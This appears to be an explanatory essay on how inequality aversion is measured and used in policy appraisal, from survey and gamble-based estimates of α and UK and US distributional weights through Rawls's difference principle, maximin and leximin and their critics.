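The *Technical Annexes Green Book Discount Rate Review*, from an independent review for the UK Treasury in June 2026, separates the two sources of curvature in the same way and calls the second prioritarian. Hammitt (2026) adds that nobody has an objective method for comparing wellbeing between people, and that every way of estimating the marginal utility of income requires strong assumptions. He concludes that analysts must choose their weights by judgment.

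### Ways of choosing the number

People can find their own α by imagining a leaky transfer. In *Equality and Efficiency* (1975), Arthur Okun pictured a government carrying money from the rich to the poor in a leaky bucket. The largest leak a person would tolerate determines their α. If the giver has twice as much as the recipient, the limit is 29% at α = ½, 50% at α = 1 and 75% at α = 2. If the giver has four times as much, the limits are 50%, 75% and 94%. Someone who accepts a 75% leak in the first case but not a 94% leak in the second doesn't have an isoelastic view, so it helps to try several gaps before choosing a value.

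Surveys that ask about such transfers of income usually find an α between 0.1 and 0.5, according to Layard and Oparina (2026), in *What is the public's social welfare function?* These values are surprisingly low, because even the plain sum rule would justify an α above 1 if the benefit of extra income falls as steeply with income as most estimates of μ suggest. Respondents may think the richer person is entitled to the money, a consideration that no aggregation rule of this kind includes.

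Another type of survey asks people to choose between two societies, one with a higher average income and the other with less inequality. Layard and Oparina report that these choices imply values of the inequality-aversion parameter from 1 to over 3.

Economists also infer the parameter from past policy. Suppose that a government designs income tax so that everybody sacrifices the same amount of wellbeing. Then, for isoelastic wellbeing,

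μ = ln(1 − marginal tax rate) / ln(1 − average tax rate)

If a person pays 20% of their income in tax, and 30% on the last pound, the implied μ is 1.6. Groom and Maddison used UK tax schedules to estimate μ at about 1.5 for recent years and 1.57 for 1949 to 2010. However, the Green Book Discount Rate Review points out that tax schedules also reflect revenue needs, work incentives, avoidance and political bargaining. It is also somewhat circular to evaluate policy with weights that assume past policy was right.

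Groom and Maddison also estimated μ from how households shift spending over time (about 1.6) and how much insurance they buy (2.19). Layard and colleagues obtained 1.32 in 2008 from the relation between income and life satisfaction. Groom and Maddison's pooled estimate is 1.53. All these methods concern money, and only the tax schedules give evidence of how people think society should treat the worse off.

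Arguments from principle can narrow the range of α without a survey. Anyone persuaded by Broome's reading of Harsanyi's theorem will set α = 0 for wellbeing. At α = 1, doubling anyone's wellbeing is equally valuable, whatever level they start from. Above 1, the value of improving a life has a ceiling. At α = 2, for example, raising one person from 1 to 2 outweighs any finite improvement for another person who is at 2. Someone who finds that absurd has a reason to keep α at 1 or below. But Sen's disabled person got the larger share of income only when α was above 1, so anyone who wants that result has a reason to choose a higher value.

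### Asking the public about wellbeing

Layard and Oparina put the question in terms of wellbeing instead of money. YouGov, a polling company, ran their survey of 2,068 UK adults in August 2025. Respondents first rated their own life satisfaction from 0 to 10 and saw how other people in the UK had answered. The main question was how valuable it is to raise another person's score by one point from each starting level. Respondents were told to suppose that a move from 2 to 3 was worth 100 units, and they then rated each later step on a dial from 0 (not at all important) to 100 (very important).

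| Step | 2→3 | 3→4 | 4→5 | 5→6 | 6→7 | 7→8 | 8→9 | 9→10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median importance | 100 (set) | 83 | 80 | 72 | 69 | 60 | 50 | 49 |

Layard and Oparina estimated α by measuring how quickly the logarithm of importance falls as the logarithm of the starting level rises, using the seven steps that respondents chose themselves. Their estimate was 0.48, with a standard error of 0.013. Median importance falls from 83 for the step that starts at 3 to 49 for the step that starts at 9, so tripling the starting level multiplies it by 3^(−0.48).

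This is close to adding up square roots, and it can reverse a policy decision. In Layard and Oparina's example, one policy moves 1,000 people from 2 to 3 and another moves 1,500 people from 8 to 9 at the same cost. The second ranks higher under simple addition, but the first ranks higher with the public's weights, by 100,000 to 75,000.

The small standard error makes the estimate look firmer than it is. Including the fixed first step lowers α to 0.39, and estimating the mean instead of the median raises it to 0.62. Many people also struggled with the task, which is a bigger problem. About 21% reported that the questions made no sense at all, and their α was −0.10. It was 0.36, 0.43 and 0.68 at the next three levels of clarity, and 0.61 among the 27% who said the questions made complete sense. Difficulty showed a similar pattern. α was −0.09 among the 16% who found the task very difficult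 and 0.51 among those who found it very easy.

Confused respondents tended to give every step about the same value, which produces an α near zero whatever they believe. Layard and Oparina suggest that 0.48 may therefore understate the public's aversion to inequality. That seems likely, but better-educated people found the questions clearer, so excluding confused respondents would overrepresent the better educated.

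Inequality aversion also varied with people's own position. Those who rated their own lives at 10 had an α of 0.14, while those who rated theirs at 7 or below had values between 0.48 and 0.57. But people with household incomes of £60,000 or more were slightly more averse to inequality than people with less than £20,000 (0.54 against 0.44).

The estimate also has some of the same ambiguity as the income studies. A respondent may value a move from 2 to 3 above a move from 9 to 10 because she gives priority to people in misery, or because she thinks the lower move changes a life more. Layard and Oparina assume that the points are equally spaced, and cite evidence that people's answers are about equally consistent on retesting all along the scale. That evidence gives some support to equal spacing, but it doesn't show that respondents assumed it when they set the dials.

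### Gambles with life satisfaction

Cooper, Fredrich and colleagues used gambles instead in *Individual utilities of life satisfaction reveal inequality aversion unrelated to political alignment* (2025; published in *Social Indicators Research* in 2026). They described five imaginary people to 300 UK participants. The first loves their job, family and sport, and the last is unable to work, always lonely and often short of money. The median ratings of the five lives were 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2.

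In the personal questions, participants chose between keeping one of these lives for certain and taking a medical gamble that might lead to a better or a worse one. In the social questions, they acted as policymakers and chose between two policies. One gave everybody the same life, and the other made some people better off and others worse off. Participants knew the second policy would affect them too, but not how. Each gamble began with a 1 in 2 chance of the worse outcome. Each time a participant refused, the chance fell, first to 1 in 5, then to 1 in 10, 1 in 100 and so on, down to 1 in a million.

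If someone is indifferent when the chance of the worse outcome is p, the possible loss matters (1 − p)/p times as much to them as the possible gain. For policies that involved neighbouring lives and no deaths, the median ratio was 6.1, which corresponds to refusing a policy that harms 1 person in 5 and accepting one that harms 1 in 10. The median ratio for people's own lives was 2.2. Neither kind of aversion was significantly related to position on a left-right scale.

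Harsanyi's observer has an equal chance of being anyone, so her attitude to inequality comes entirely from her attitude to risk, and the two ratios should match. Most of Cooper and colleagues' participants instead treated inequality between people as worse than an equivalent risk to themselves. They may have been wrong to do so, but a designer who takes α from people's private gambles will understate how strongly those people object to inequality.

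Cooper and colleagues also calculated equally distributed equivalents for the UK, where mean life satisfaction was 7.45. Based on answers to the social questions, the actual distribution was as good as everyone having a life satisfaction of 6.53 when the researchers averaged participants' utilities, or 5.69 when they used the median curve. For the personal questions, the figures were 6.99 and 6.80.

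Much of this depends on how people handle small probabilities. If participants treat a 1-in-a-million chance as much larger, they will refuse gambles they would otherwise accept. When Cooper and colleagues applied a standard correction for this, the range of losses from inequality fell from 0.46–1.76 points to 0.30–0.74 points. The correction is uncertain because it extrapolates from an experiment that tested no probability below 1 in 100.

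### Years of healthy life

Robson, Harlass and Brück (2026), in *Health Inequality Aversion and Rank-Dependent Income Weights in the Netherlands*, asked 1,101 Dutch adults to choose between health programmes for two groups. They measured each group's health by quality-adjusted life expectancy, which counts a year in poor health as less than a full year. Programme A left the healthier group with 81 years and the less healthy group with 65. Programme B left the healthier group with 77, and gave the less healthy group 70 years in the first question, 69 in the next, and so on down to 64.

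The median respondent switched from B to A when the less healthy group's level under B fell from 67 to 66. That corresponds to giving up about 2.5 years in total for greater equality and to an α of 5.36. Nearly 14% of respondents chose B even when the less healthy group gained nothing and the healthier group lost four years, a preference that no value of α can represent.

Robson and colleagues excluded 629 of the 1,101 people from the main analysis because they failed checks on comprehension, speed or consistency, or gave patterns of answers that fitted no category. Among classifiable answers, 18.3% of those from low-quality respondents showed the most extreme preference for helping the healthier group, compared with 1.1% of those from high-quality respondents. Confusion pulled answers towards zero on Layard and Oparina's dial but towards both extremes in Robson and colleagues' series of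 choices, so discarding poor responses doesn't always move α in the same direction.

The median of 5.36 is also less precise than it appears, because the design allowed only a few values, and the nearest were 3.86 and 7.43. Studies of inequality in health between richer and poorer groups have found higher medians elsewhere, including 10.95 in England, 12.12 in the United States and 27.16 in Australia. A Norwegian study that did not mention income found 3.52. Robson and colleagues warn that differences in framing, samples and quality checks may explain part of this spread.

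### Why the estimates differ

The Dutch value of 5.36 and Layard and Oparina's 0.48 imply similar degrees of priority for the worse off in these comparisons. At 5.36, an extra healthy year for someone with 62 years counts 2.6 times as much as one for someone with 74. At 0.48, a point of life satisfaction counts about twice as much at level 2 as at level 9. The parameters differ because 74 is only 19% more than 62, whereas 9 is four and a half times 2.

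If an analyst applied the Dutch value of 5.36 to the life satisfaction scale, a point at level 2 would count more than 3,000 times as much as a point at level 9. Applying 0.48 to years of healthy life would give the less healthy Dutch group only 9% extra weight. The appropriate α also depends on where the scale's zero is set. If the analyst counted only the years of healthy life beyond the first 50, the two groups would have 12 and 24 years, and the same priority of 2.6 to 1 would correspond to an α of about 1.4.

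| Evidence | Scale | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Survey questions about transfers | income | 0.1 to 0.5 |
| Choices between societies | income | 1 to over 3 |
| UK tax schedules | income | about 1.5 to 1.6 |
| Insurance purchases | income | 2.2 |
| Income and reported life satisfaction | income | 1.3 |
| Layard and Oparina's dials | life satisfaction, 0 to 10 | 0.48 |
| Cooper and colleagues' social gambles | life satisfaction, 0 to 10 | roughly 1.8 to 3.3 |
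| Robson and colleagues' health programmes | healthy years from birth | 5.36 |

The figure for the social gambles is converted from Layard and Oparina's comparison of the two UK studies, which set the value of moving someone from 2 to 4 at 100. Moving someone from 8 to 10 is worth between about 2 and 13 in Cooper and colleagues' data, depending on how one combines the participants, and over 50 in Layard and Oparina's own data. An isoelastic rule reproduces the range of 2 to 13 with an α of about 1.8 to 3.3. Both studies used the same scale in the same country, so most of the gap between their results must come from the method.

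This is partly because the questions differ. Layard and Oparina asked about a gain to one person, with no loss to anyone else. Cooper and colleagues asked about policies that would make some people worse off, and participants may have refused them partly because they object to causing harm. Choices between whole societies can also express a dislike of inequality itself, or worry about one's own place in them.

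The question's format also affects the answers. An α of 5 would put the last step at 0.05 on Layard and Oparina's dial, so respondents could hardly express such a view on it. A ladder of probabilities that descends to one in a million makes extreme answers easy to give. For life satisfaction, an α of 0.5 is a defensible starting point because the question was about helping people, but the calculation should also include values of up to about 3.

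### What governments and the UN use

The UK gives extra weight to money that goes to poorer households. Under HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2026), the government's guidance on evaluating spending proposals, the weight for a group is

(national median income / the group's median income)^1.3

after adjusting for household size. A pound counts as £2.46 for a group with half the national median and as 41p for a group with twice the median. Officials who use the weights must also present the unweighted results.

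The Treasury explains 1.3 as an estimate of how fast the marginal utility of income falls. In the terms above, it is a μ, and the α for wellbeing is zero. Layard and Oparina note that evaluations using life satisfaction directly also usually value a point equally for everybody. So the UK applies the sum rule, after adjusting for the falling marginal utility of income. Poor people in groups that are not poor on average get too little weight, because everyone in a group is given the weight of its median member.

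HM Treasury uses more than one value for the elasticity. Its *Green Book supplementary guidance discounting* sets it at 1.0 for comparing people now with richer people in the future. The *Green Book Discount Rate Review* accepts that this differs in principle from comparing richer and poorer people today, but recommends a common value for simplicity.

It can also be hard to tell who ends up with a benefit. The Department for Transport's *The role of distributional weights in transport appraisal* (2026) considers how gains in one market pass into others. If a better bus service raises rents, for instance, an appraisal may apply the weight for low-income passengers to money that their landlords receive.

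The United Nations Development Programme has published an Inequality-adjusted Human Development Index since 2010. The ordinary index combines life expectancy, education and income, and the adjusted one lowers each in proportion to its Atkinson index at α = 1. If one person has 4 years of schooling and another has 16, the mean is 10 but the geometric mean is 8, so the education score would lose 20%.

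One person with no schooling would make the geometric mean zero, so the UN's statisticians add a year to everybody's schooling before measuring inequality. This reduces the loss in the example to 16%. They also treat the three dimensions separately, often with data from different surveys. The index therefore can't show whether the same people in a country are poor, uneducated and short-lived or whether these disadvantages fall on different people.

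The United States adopted distributional weights and then dropped them. In November 2023 the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees federal regulation, revised its guidance on regulatory analysis, Circular A-4, and offered agencies the same formula as the UK's, with an exponent of 1.4. If the median household income is $75,000, a dollar counts as $4.70 for a group with an income of $25,000 and as 25 cents for one with an income of $200,000. The guidance exempted reductions in the risk of death, for which agencies already used the same value for rich and poor.

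All the past presidents of the Society for Benefit-Cost Analysis signed a letter against the weights. One objection is that cash would often help poor people more cheaply. With a weight of 4.7, an agency could justify spending over $116,000 to protect a house worth $25,000, although the owner would probably rather have half that money. This is a good argument when the agency can hand out cash, but it usually can't, so its choice is between protecting the house and doing nothing for the owner.

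The revised circular applied to proposed rules from March 2024, according to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*. President Trump ordered its withdrawal at the end of January 2025, and the budget office rescinded it in February and restored the 2003 version, according to Dudley. Vought (2025), in *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94*, then revoked a companion circular for federal programmes, which contained the same weights, and restored the 1992 version. Neither withdrawal was based on new evidence about the exponent. A dollar again counts equally whoever receives it, which is equivalent to an exponent of zero, well below nearly every estimate of how the benefit of money declines as income rises.

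### Aversion that changes with circumstances

With a fixed α, halving everybody's wellbeing in both of two options never changes which is better. Echenique, Mekonnen and Yenmez (2026), in *Endogenous Inequality Aversion*, question this by pointing to medical triage. Doctors often treat the sickest patients first in normal times, but under crisis guidelines they are supposed to treat the patients most likely to survive. New York's 2015 guidelines on ventilators in an influenza pandemic, for example, were meant to save the most lives.

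The obvious formulation, which uses the sum rule when overall welfare is below some threshold and maximin when it is above, can leave neither rule applicable, because the overall level depends on which rule is used. Suppose there is one ventilator for two patients. It would raise a frail patient's chance of survival from 10% to 20%, or a stronger patient's from 50% to 100%. Set the threshold at 40%. Under the sum rule, the stronger patient gets the ventilator and the average chance rises to 55%, which is above the threshold, so the sum rule shouldn't apply. Under maximin, the frail patient gets it and the lowest chance is 20%, which is below the threshold, so maximin shouldn't apply either.

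Echenique and colleagues avoid the contradiction by making the priority for the worst off depend on the score itself. In their simplest version, levels run from 0 to 1, and the score v satisfies

v = (1 − v) × average + v × lowest

so that v = average / (1 + average − lowest). A low score puts most of the weight on the average, and a high score puts more on the worst-off person.

Suppose there are 100 such patients and 60 ventilators. If 10 patients are frail, treating the stronger patients first saves 76 people on average, and the lowest chance of survival is 10%. Treating the frail first saves 72 on average and raises the lowest chance to 20%. This scores higher, at 0.474 compared with 0.458, so the frail go first. If 30 patients are frail, treating the stronger patients first saves 68 on average and scores 0.430, while treating the frail first saves 56 and scores 0.412, so the stronger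 patients go first.

A planner whose priorities never change could also produce this triage-like pattern. Someone who always puts 55% of the weight on the average and 45% on the lowest chance would make both choices, because helping the frail first saves 4 fewer lives in one case and 12 fewer in the other. Doctors' behaviour in a pandemic is therefore weak evidence that their aversion to inequality has fallen, since equality may simply require giving up more lives than before.

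A clearer test is to lower everyone's prospects in proportion. If every chance of survival in the case with 10 frail patients is cut by 60%, with or without a ventilator, the fixed mixture still puts the frail first, as would any fixed α that did so before. Echenique and colleagues' rule now puts the stronger patients first, by 0.241 to 0.238. Accepting this means believing that a bad situation for everybody weakens the claims of the worst off, even when helping them requires no greater proportional sacrifice.

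Many people would hold the reverse, that priority for the worst off should grow as overall welfare falls, and Echenique and colleagues also characterize rules of this kind. Their example is vaccinating the most vulnerable people early in a pandemic, then switching to the most efficient schedule once immunity is widespread. One such rule uses pure maximin until the worst-off person reaches a set level, and the unweighted sum after that.

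## Rawls, maximin and the resources the worst off can absorb, from 1971

A priority-weighted rule with a very high α gives the worst off almost absolute priority, but few people have argued for absolute priority on that basis. Most of the arguments go back to the political philosopher John Rawls. He was writing about how to design a society's institutions, and the principle he defended isn't about wellbeing levels.

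### The difference principle

In *A Theory of Justice* (1999), a revision of his 1971 book, Rawls requires social and economic inequalities to be "to the greatest expected benefit of the least advantaged". He calls this the difference principle. Equal basic liberties and fair equality of opportunity take priority over it. The final wording, as quoted in Pomona College's *Rawls's Principles of Justice*, also makes the difference principle subject to a principle about what each generation should save for the next.

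Rawls applies the principle to the basic structure of society, meaning major institutions such as the constitution, markets and property law. He compares the life prospects of typical members of social groups, measured in primary goods. These are things a rational person wants whatever else they want, including rights, liberties, opportunities, income and wealth. He holds people responsible for how much satisfaction they get from these goods, so he does not measure it. Arrow (1973), in *Some Ordinalist-Utilitarian Notes on Rawls's Theory of Justice*, gives the example of one person who is content with water and soy flour and another who is desperate without fine claret and plovers' eggs. If their incomes are equal, Rawls counts them as equally well off.

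The principle permits inequality that helps the people at the bottom. Suppose entrepreneurs can expect 10 units of primary goods and unskilled workers 5 under a high tax on profits. A moderate tax encourages investment and raises these expectations to 20 and 7. Under a low tax, they are 30 and 6. Rawls would call the moderate tax perfectly just. The high tax is "just throughout" but not the best arrangement, since both groups could gain. The low tax is unjust, because the workers would do better if the entrepreneurs had less. If the numbers were wellbeing levels and there were two workers for every entrepreneur, the sum rule would choose the low tax, because one entrepreneur and two workers would have a total of 42, compared with 34 under the moderate tax.

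### From institutions to wellbeing levels

Economists soon replaced primary goods with wellbeing and social groups with individuals. Arrow treats Rawls's principle as maximin over people's utilities. In *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion*, Rawls (1974) noted that economists were using the principle to study income tax. He called it maximin there, as they did, but in the revised book he explains that he avoids the name because it normally refers to a rule for choice under uncertainty. *On the relevance of John Rawls's theory of justice to welfare economics* (1995) calls it an error to treat the difference principle as the essence of Rawls's work.

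The change lets maximin rank any outcomes for which someone has wellbeing numbers, but it leaves out much of what Rawls cared about. He held that nobody can judge a distribution apart from the institutions that produced it and what people did in good faith under them. A ranking based only on wellbeing ignores these facts. *On the possibility of non-aggregative priority for the worst off*, by Fleurbaey, Tungodden and Vallentyne, gives the example of a person who goes jogging. If the benefits are the same, a ranking by benefits alone treats forcing her to go as no worse than encouraging her.

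Maximin also needed a way to break ties. Rawls described a "lexical" version of his principle, which is leximin applied to social groups, citing Sen's *Collective Choice and Social Welfare* (1970). He doubted that it would matter in practice, because he thought a large gain to the better off could surely be made to help the worst off a little. Boyer (2024), in *On The Univocity of Rawls's Difference Principle*, reports that scholars have nonetheless usually followed Sen in identifying the difference principle with leximin.

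The philosopher G. A. Cohen showed that leximin is hard to reconcile with the view that an inequality is just only when it makes the worst off better off. Leximin ranks (5, 10) above (5, 8), but on that view the extra 2 units are unjustified. Gibson (2021), in *Rawlsian Contractualism and Healthcare Allocation*, replies that the difference principle sets fair terms of cooperation and need not settle every such comparison. That may be right about Rawls, but anyone who needs a complete ranking still has to choose, and leximin at least never withholds a benefit that makes nobody worse off.

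### Choosing behind a veil of ignorance

Rawls asks what principles people would agree on behind a "veil of ignorance", where they don't know their own class, talents or aims. Harsanyi had used a similar device, but he gave his observer an equal chance of being anyone, which leads to maximizing average utility. Rawls denies that people behind the veil have any basis for assigning probabilities. He argues that they should follow the maximin rule and pick the option whose worst outcome is least bad.

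Rawls doesn't recommend such caution in everyday life. Gibson lists three features of the choice that are supposed to justify the caution. The people choosing don't know the probabilities, they care little about gains above a certain point, and some alternatives could leave them in a position nobody could accept, such as having no basic liberties.

Harsanyi attacked the maximin rule in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?* (1975). In his example, someone in New York can take a dull, badly paid job there or an interesting, well-paid one in Chicago that requires a flight. The worst outcome is a plane crash, so a maximin chooser stays in New York. Rawls can answer that the risk of a crash is known to be tiny, so his first condition for using maximin fails. Harsanyi's more general objection is that a rational person who doesn't know the probabilities should still assign some,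 and that following maximin amounts to treating the worst outcome as almost certain.

Arrow shows that Harsanyi's method can come close to Rawls's conclusion, but only if the observer is extremely averse to risk. A cautious observer's utility might be −U^(−a), where U is a person's level and a is a positive number. This is the isoelastic rule with α equal to a + 1, so her ranking approaches maximin as a increases. Rawls, however, says he doesn't assume extreme attitudes to risk.

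Rawls later conceded that the maximin rule alone can't justify the difference principle, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Argument for the Difference Principle and the Four Stage Sequence* explains. Maximin reasoning is meant to guard against disaster, but people could live with the worst outcome under a mixed rule that protects basic liberties and opportunities, guarantees everyone a decent minimum, and then maximizes the average. Rawls admitted that such rules are "much more difficult to argue against" than plain utilitarianism.

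Rawls relied on other arguments against the mixed rule. One, which he calls the strains of commitment, is that people shouldn't agree to a principle they couldn't bring themselves to follow if they turned out to be at the bottom. He thought a minimum income alone could leave a discouraged underclass that withdraws from public life. Another argument, based on reciprocity, starts from an equal division of income and wealth and lets the better off gain only in ways that also benefit the worse off. Otsuka (2025), in *Reciprocity, Justifiability to Each, and the Difference Principle*, explains that gains from an unequal starting point would be tainted by bargaining power that came from earlier injustices.

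The argument about an underclass depends on a prediction about how people would feel. That prediction may be correct, but a sufficiently generous minimum might prevent the same discouragement. The reciprocity argument is better, although it applies only to people who contribute to a shared economy.

### What groups chose in the laboratory

The political scientists Norman Frohlich and Joe Oppenheimer tested the veil of ignorance in experiments that they began in the 1980s and described in *Choosing Justice* (1992). Groups of five students studied four principles for distributing income: maximizing the average, maximizing the lowest income (the floor), maximizing the average subject to a guaranteed floor, and maximizing the average subject to a limit on the gap between the highest and lowest incomes.

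In the earlier wellbeing example, the first principle picks A and the second picks C. The third picks B with a floor of 3, and the fourth picks D with a maximum gap of 5.

Each group had to agree unanimously on a principle, and on the amount of any floor or maximum gap. The experimenters then assigned the members to income classes at random and paid them accordingly. If a group failed to agree, the experimenters chose its income distribution at random.

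Of about 80 groups from the United States, Canada and Poland, roughly 78% chose the highest average with a guaranteed floor. About 12% chose the highest average with no constraint, and about 9% limited the gap. Only one group chose to maximize the floor.

These results are weak evidence about the choice Rawls had in mind. A bad draw cost a student a few dollars, so the experiment had no equivalent of losing one's liberty or spending one's life in poverty. The results are better evidence that people who don't know their position want a guaranteed minimum without wanting to maximize it. The most popular principle was essentially the mixed rule that Rawls found hard to argue against. But how much it differs from maximin depends on the floor. With a floor of 4 instead of 3, a group applying the principle to the wellbeing example would pick C, as maximin does.

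### The separateness of persons

Another argument for maximin appeals to the separateness of persons rather than to a veil of ignorance. Someone may sensibly accept a painful operation for the sake of many healthy years, because the same person gets the benefit. Rawls objects that utilitarians extend this reasoning to society as a whole, where one person suffers the loss and another gets the benefit. Tännsjö (2021), in *Setting Health-Care Priorities*, takes this separateness to be the rationale for maximin and leximin. He reasons that if a gain to one person can't compensate another for a loss, we shouldn't add up gains and losses across people, and should make the worst-off person as well off as possible.

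The second step doesn't follow from the first, as Gibson and Tännsjö acknowledge. Nozick started from the same idea and concluded that nobody may take from one person to benefit another. Maximin requires such transfers when they help the worst off. Arrow raises this objection to Rawls's complaint that utilitarians treat some people as means to the welfare of others. If the talents of the more able must serve the less able, he asks, "is this not using some people as means?" Defenders of maximin therefore need a separate reason for giving priority to the worse off.

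### Hammond's equity condition

The economist Peter Hammond supplied such a reason in *Equity, Arrow's Conditions, and Rawls' Difference Principle* (1976), with an equity condition about two people. It built on the requirement Sen had proposed for the disabled person in his example. Suppose one person is worse off than another in both of two outcomes, and everyone else is equally well off in either outcome. The condition requires that the outcome which is better for the worse-off person be at least as good overall as the other.

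The condition resembles the Pigou-Dalton principle but is much stronger, because the worse-off person's gain need not match the better-off person's loss. For example, the gain may be 0.01 and the loss 5.

It yields leximin when combined with strong Pareto, anonymity and a transitive ranking. Options B and C from the earlier example, with levels (3, 4, 8, 9) and (4, 4, 4, 5), show how.

1. Start from B. Raise the first person from 3 to 3.3 and lower the fourth from 9 to 4.5. The first person is still worse off than the fourth, so (3.3, 4, 8, 4.5) is at least as good as B.
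2. Raise the first person again, from 3.3 to 3.6, and lower the third from 8 to 3.9. The first person is still worse off than the third, so (3.6, 4, 3.9, 4.5) is at least as good as the previous outcome.
3. Compare this with C. Three people are better off in C and the second is at 4 in both, so C is better by strong Pareto.

By transitivity, C is better than B. The same method works for any two outcomes whose lowest levels differ. We split the worst-off person's gain into steps and pair each step with a loss for one of the people above. If the lowest levels are equal, we set those people aside and start with the next lowest. Anonymity extends the result to cases where different people occupy the lowest places.

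The proof also shows why the condition is hard to accept. Each use of it compares only two people, and many readers will feel some sympathy for the worse-off one. But one person's gain of 1 unit can be split into a million steps, each with a large loss for a different person, and by transitivity the condition then favours that gain over all million losses together. Someone who finds this unacceptable has good reason to reject the condition, since even for two people it places no limit on how much the better-off person may lose.

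### How one person can absorb a budget

Arrow had imagined medical procedures that keep people "barely alive but with little satisfaction" and cost so much that everyone else falls into poverty. Maximin, he pointed out, would apparently require society to pay for them.

For example, one person might be at level 2 and gain 0.01 for each unit of resources, while nine others are at level 5 and any of them would gain 0.1 from the same unit. Under maximin, the first 300 units go to the person at level 2, who rises by 3 points to level 5, although those units could have given the other nine a total of 30 points.

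Maximin's choice doesn't depend on how many units it takes to help the worst-off person. If that person gained only 0.0001 per unit, maximin would require giving them 30,000 units to achieve the same 3-point rise. The choice would also be the same with nine million other people instead of nine. The problem continues even after all ten reach level 5, because raising everyone by another point takes 190 units, and 100 of them go to the person who was originally worst off.

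A priority-weighted rule compares the weights with the prices. At the start, a unit of wellbeing counts (5/2)^α times as much for the person at 2 as for someone at 5, but costs ten times as much to provide. That person therefore comes first only if

(5/2)^α > 10

which requires an α above about 2.5. A lower α can still direct some resources to them later, because the nine get less weight as they rise. The following table shows how each rule divides 300 units.

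| Rule | Units for the worst-off person | That person's final level | Final level of each of the nine | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum, or α = 1 | 0 | 2.00 | 8.33 | 30.0 |
| α = 2 | 47 | 2.47 | 7.81 | 25.8 |
| α = 3 | 123 | 3.23 | 6.96 | 18.9 |
| α = 5 | 192 | 3.92 | 6.21 | 12.8 |
| Maximin | 300 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 3.0 |

Below an α of about 1.6, the worst-off person receives nothing from this budget. Layard and Oparina's estimate of 0.48 is well below that. Cooper and colleagues' social gambles implied values of roughly 1.8 to 3.3, which would give the person a substantial share. Under priority weighting, then, how much of the budget the worst off absorb depends on α. Rawls described a view with smoothly declining weights as "perhaps more plausible at first sight" than the difference principle.

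Even a rule that compares people one at a time, without adding up their benefits, favours the worst-off person here only if it gives extra weight to a low starting level. An equal share of the 300 units would give each of the nine 3.33 points, while all 300 would give the worst-off person, who starts at 2, only 3 points.

The worst case for leximin is someone who can always be helped a little more. Suppose treatment brings a patient's wellbeing closer and closer to level 3 without ever reaching it, while everyone else is above 3. Each additional unit of treatment still raises the lowest level, so the patient can absorb the entire budget. If nothing could help the patient, leximin would spend nothing on them and move on to the next worst off. Someone who convincingly but falsely reports misery could also absorb the entire budget.

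### Harsanyi's medical and educational examples

Harsanyi's 1975 paper gives two examples of this kind. In the first, two patients have pneumonia and there is only enough antibiotic for one. One patient is otherwise healthy, while the other has terminal cancer and would gain only a few months from the drug. Harsanyi argues that the difference principle favours the cancer patient, who is worse off.

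This example is less decisive than it looks, because the healthy patient also dies if untreated. Suppose wellbeing covers the whole life and both patients' lives so far amount to 5. Treatment would raise the healthy patient to 8 or the cancer patient to 5.1. The untreated patient stays at 5, so the lowest level is the same either way, and leximin favours treating the healthy patient because 8 is more than 5.1. But if the cancer patient's life so far amounts to 4.9 and the drug would raise it to 5, leximin favours treating the cancer patient, so a difference of 0.1 in their past lives outweighs decades of future life.

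In the second example, a society can spend its spare money on advanced teaching for someone with a gift for mathematics or on training for someone with a severe intellectual disability. The training would achieve very little, and the mathematician would gain a great deal from the teaching. Maximin requires the society to pay for the training. This example shows the problem more clearly because the same person is worst off whichever option the society chooses.

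### Societies in which everyone gains together

Rawls first replies that such conflicts rarely occur in a just society. He describes expectations as chain-connected if anything that raises the lowest group's expectations also raises those of every group between it and the top. They are close-knit if any change in one group's expectations changes every other group's. He thinks chain connection is often likely because a society open to everyone tends to spread benefits widely, but he says the difference principle doesn't depend on it.

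Arrow finds the idea of general harmony obviously false, because cutting both welfare payments and the top rate of income tax helps the rich at the expense of the poor. He adds that if everybody's satisfaction rose together, maximin and the sum rule would recommend the same policies, and there would be no reason to argue about the rules. This reply is strong but applies only while everyone is still gaining. In the tax example, both rules prefer the moderate tax to the high one, but they disagree about the low tax, which benefits entrepreneurs and harms workers.

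Incentives limit how far maximin can go. If taxes are so high that people work much less, revenue falls and there is less money for the worst off. But this limit can still leave others very poor. Suppose a tax at rate t reduces taxable income to (1 − t) of what people would earn untaxed. Revenue is then t × (1 − t) of untaxed income, which is highest at a rate of 50%. At that rate, people earn half as much as they would untaxed and keep half of that, so they are left with a quarter of their untaxed income, though they have more free time. If all the revenue went to the worst-off person, maximin would require this rate even if the last million pounds it raised gave that person almost no benefit.

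### Institutions and social groups

Another defence is that Arrow and Harsanyi apply the principle to the wrong kind of decision. Rawls meant it for institutions, and Gibson argues that it shouldn't be used to decide directly which patient gets treatment. A theory of this kind would instead be used to judge whether the procedures for setting health priorities are fair and can be justified to everyone.

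This is a good answer to the case of the two pneumonia patients, but it is less convincing for Arrow's case, because a public health service is a lasting institution that needs a rule for deciding what to fund. Gibson says it isn't clear whether health care belongs to the basic structure. Harsanyi added in a postscript that his examples don't depend on scale. We can ask how much of its budget a society should spend on people it can help only slightly, instead of asking about two patients.

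Comparing groups instead of individuals also avoids absorption, but it can leave some of the worst off with nothing. Rawls suggested defining the least advantaged as unskilled workers, or by reference to half the median income. Suppose such a group has 100 members. One is at wellbeing level 2 and gains 0.01 per unit of resources, while the other 99 are at level 4 and gain 0.1. Each unit raises the group's average wellbeing ten times as much when it goes to one of the 99. A planner who maximizes that average is applying the sum rule within the group, and so gives nothing to the person at 2.

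The people in Arrow's example may not belong to the least advantaged group as Rawls defined it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he later restricted the group to people who take full part in economic cooperation and whose needs and capacities are in the normal range. He left the care of people with serious disabilities to other principles, which he didn't specify. Arrow had raised a related problem about someone with haemophilia who needs about $4,000 of treatment a year. If the index of primary goods omits health, that person counts as no worse off than a healthy person with the same income. Including health requires someone to decide how much money a given amount of it is worth.

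Rawls's theory avoids the absorption problem partly by setting aside the people most likely to cause it. That is reasonable in a theory of fair cooperation, but his defence of the difference principle therefore doesn't automatically support maximin over everyone's wellbeing.

### Leximin in health care

Tännsjö applies leximin directly to individual patients. He considers it defensible and claims that, in practice, it leads to much the same reforms as utilitarianism and egalitarianism. He argues that on all three views, health services should spend less on slightly extending life near its end and more on treating mental illness.

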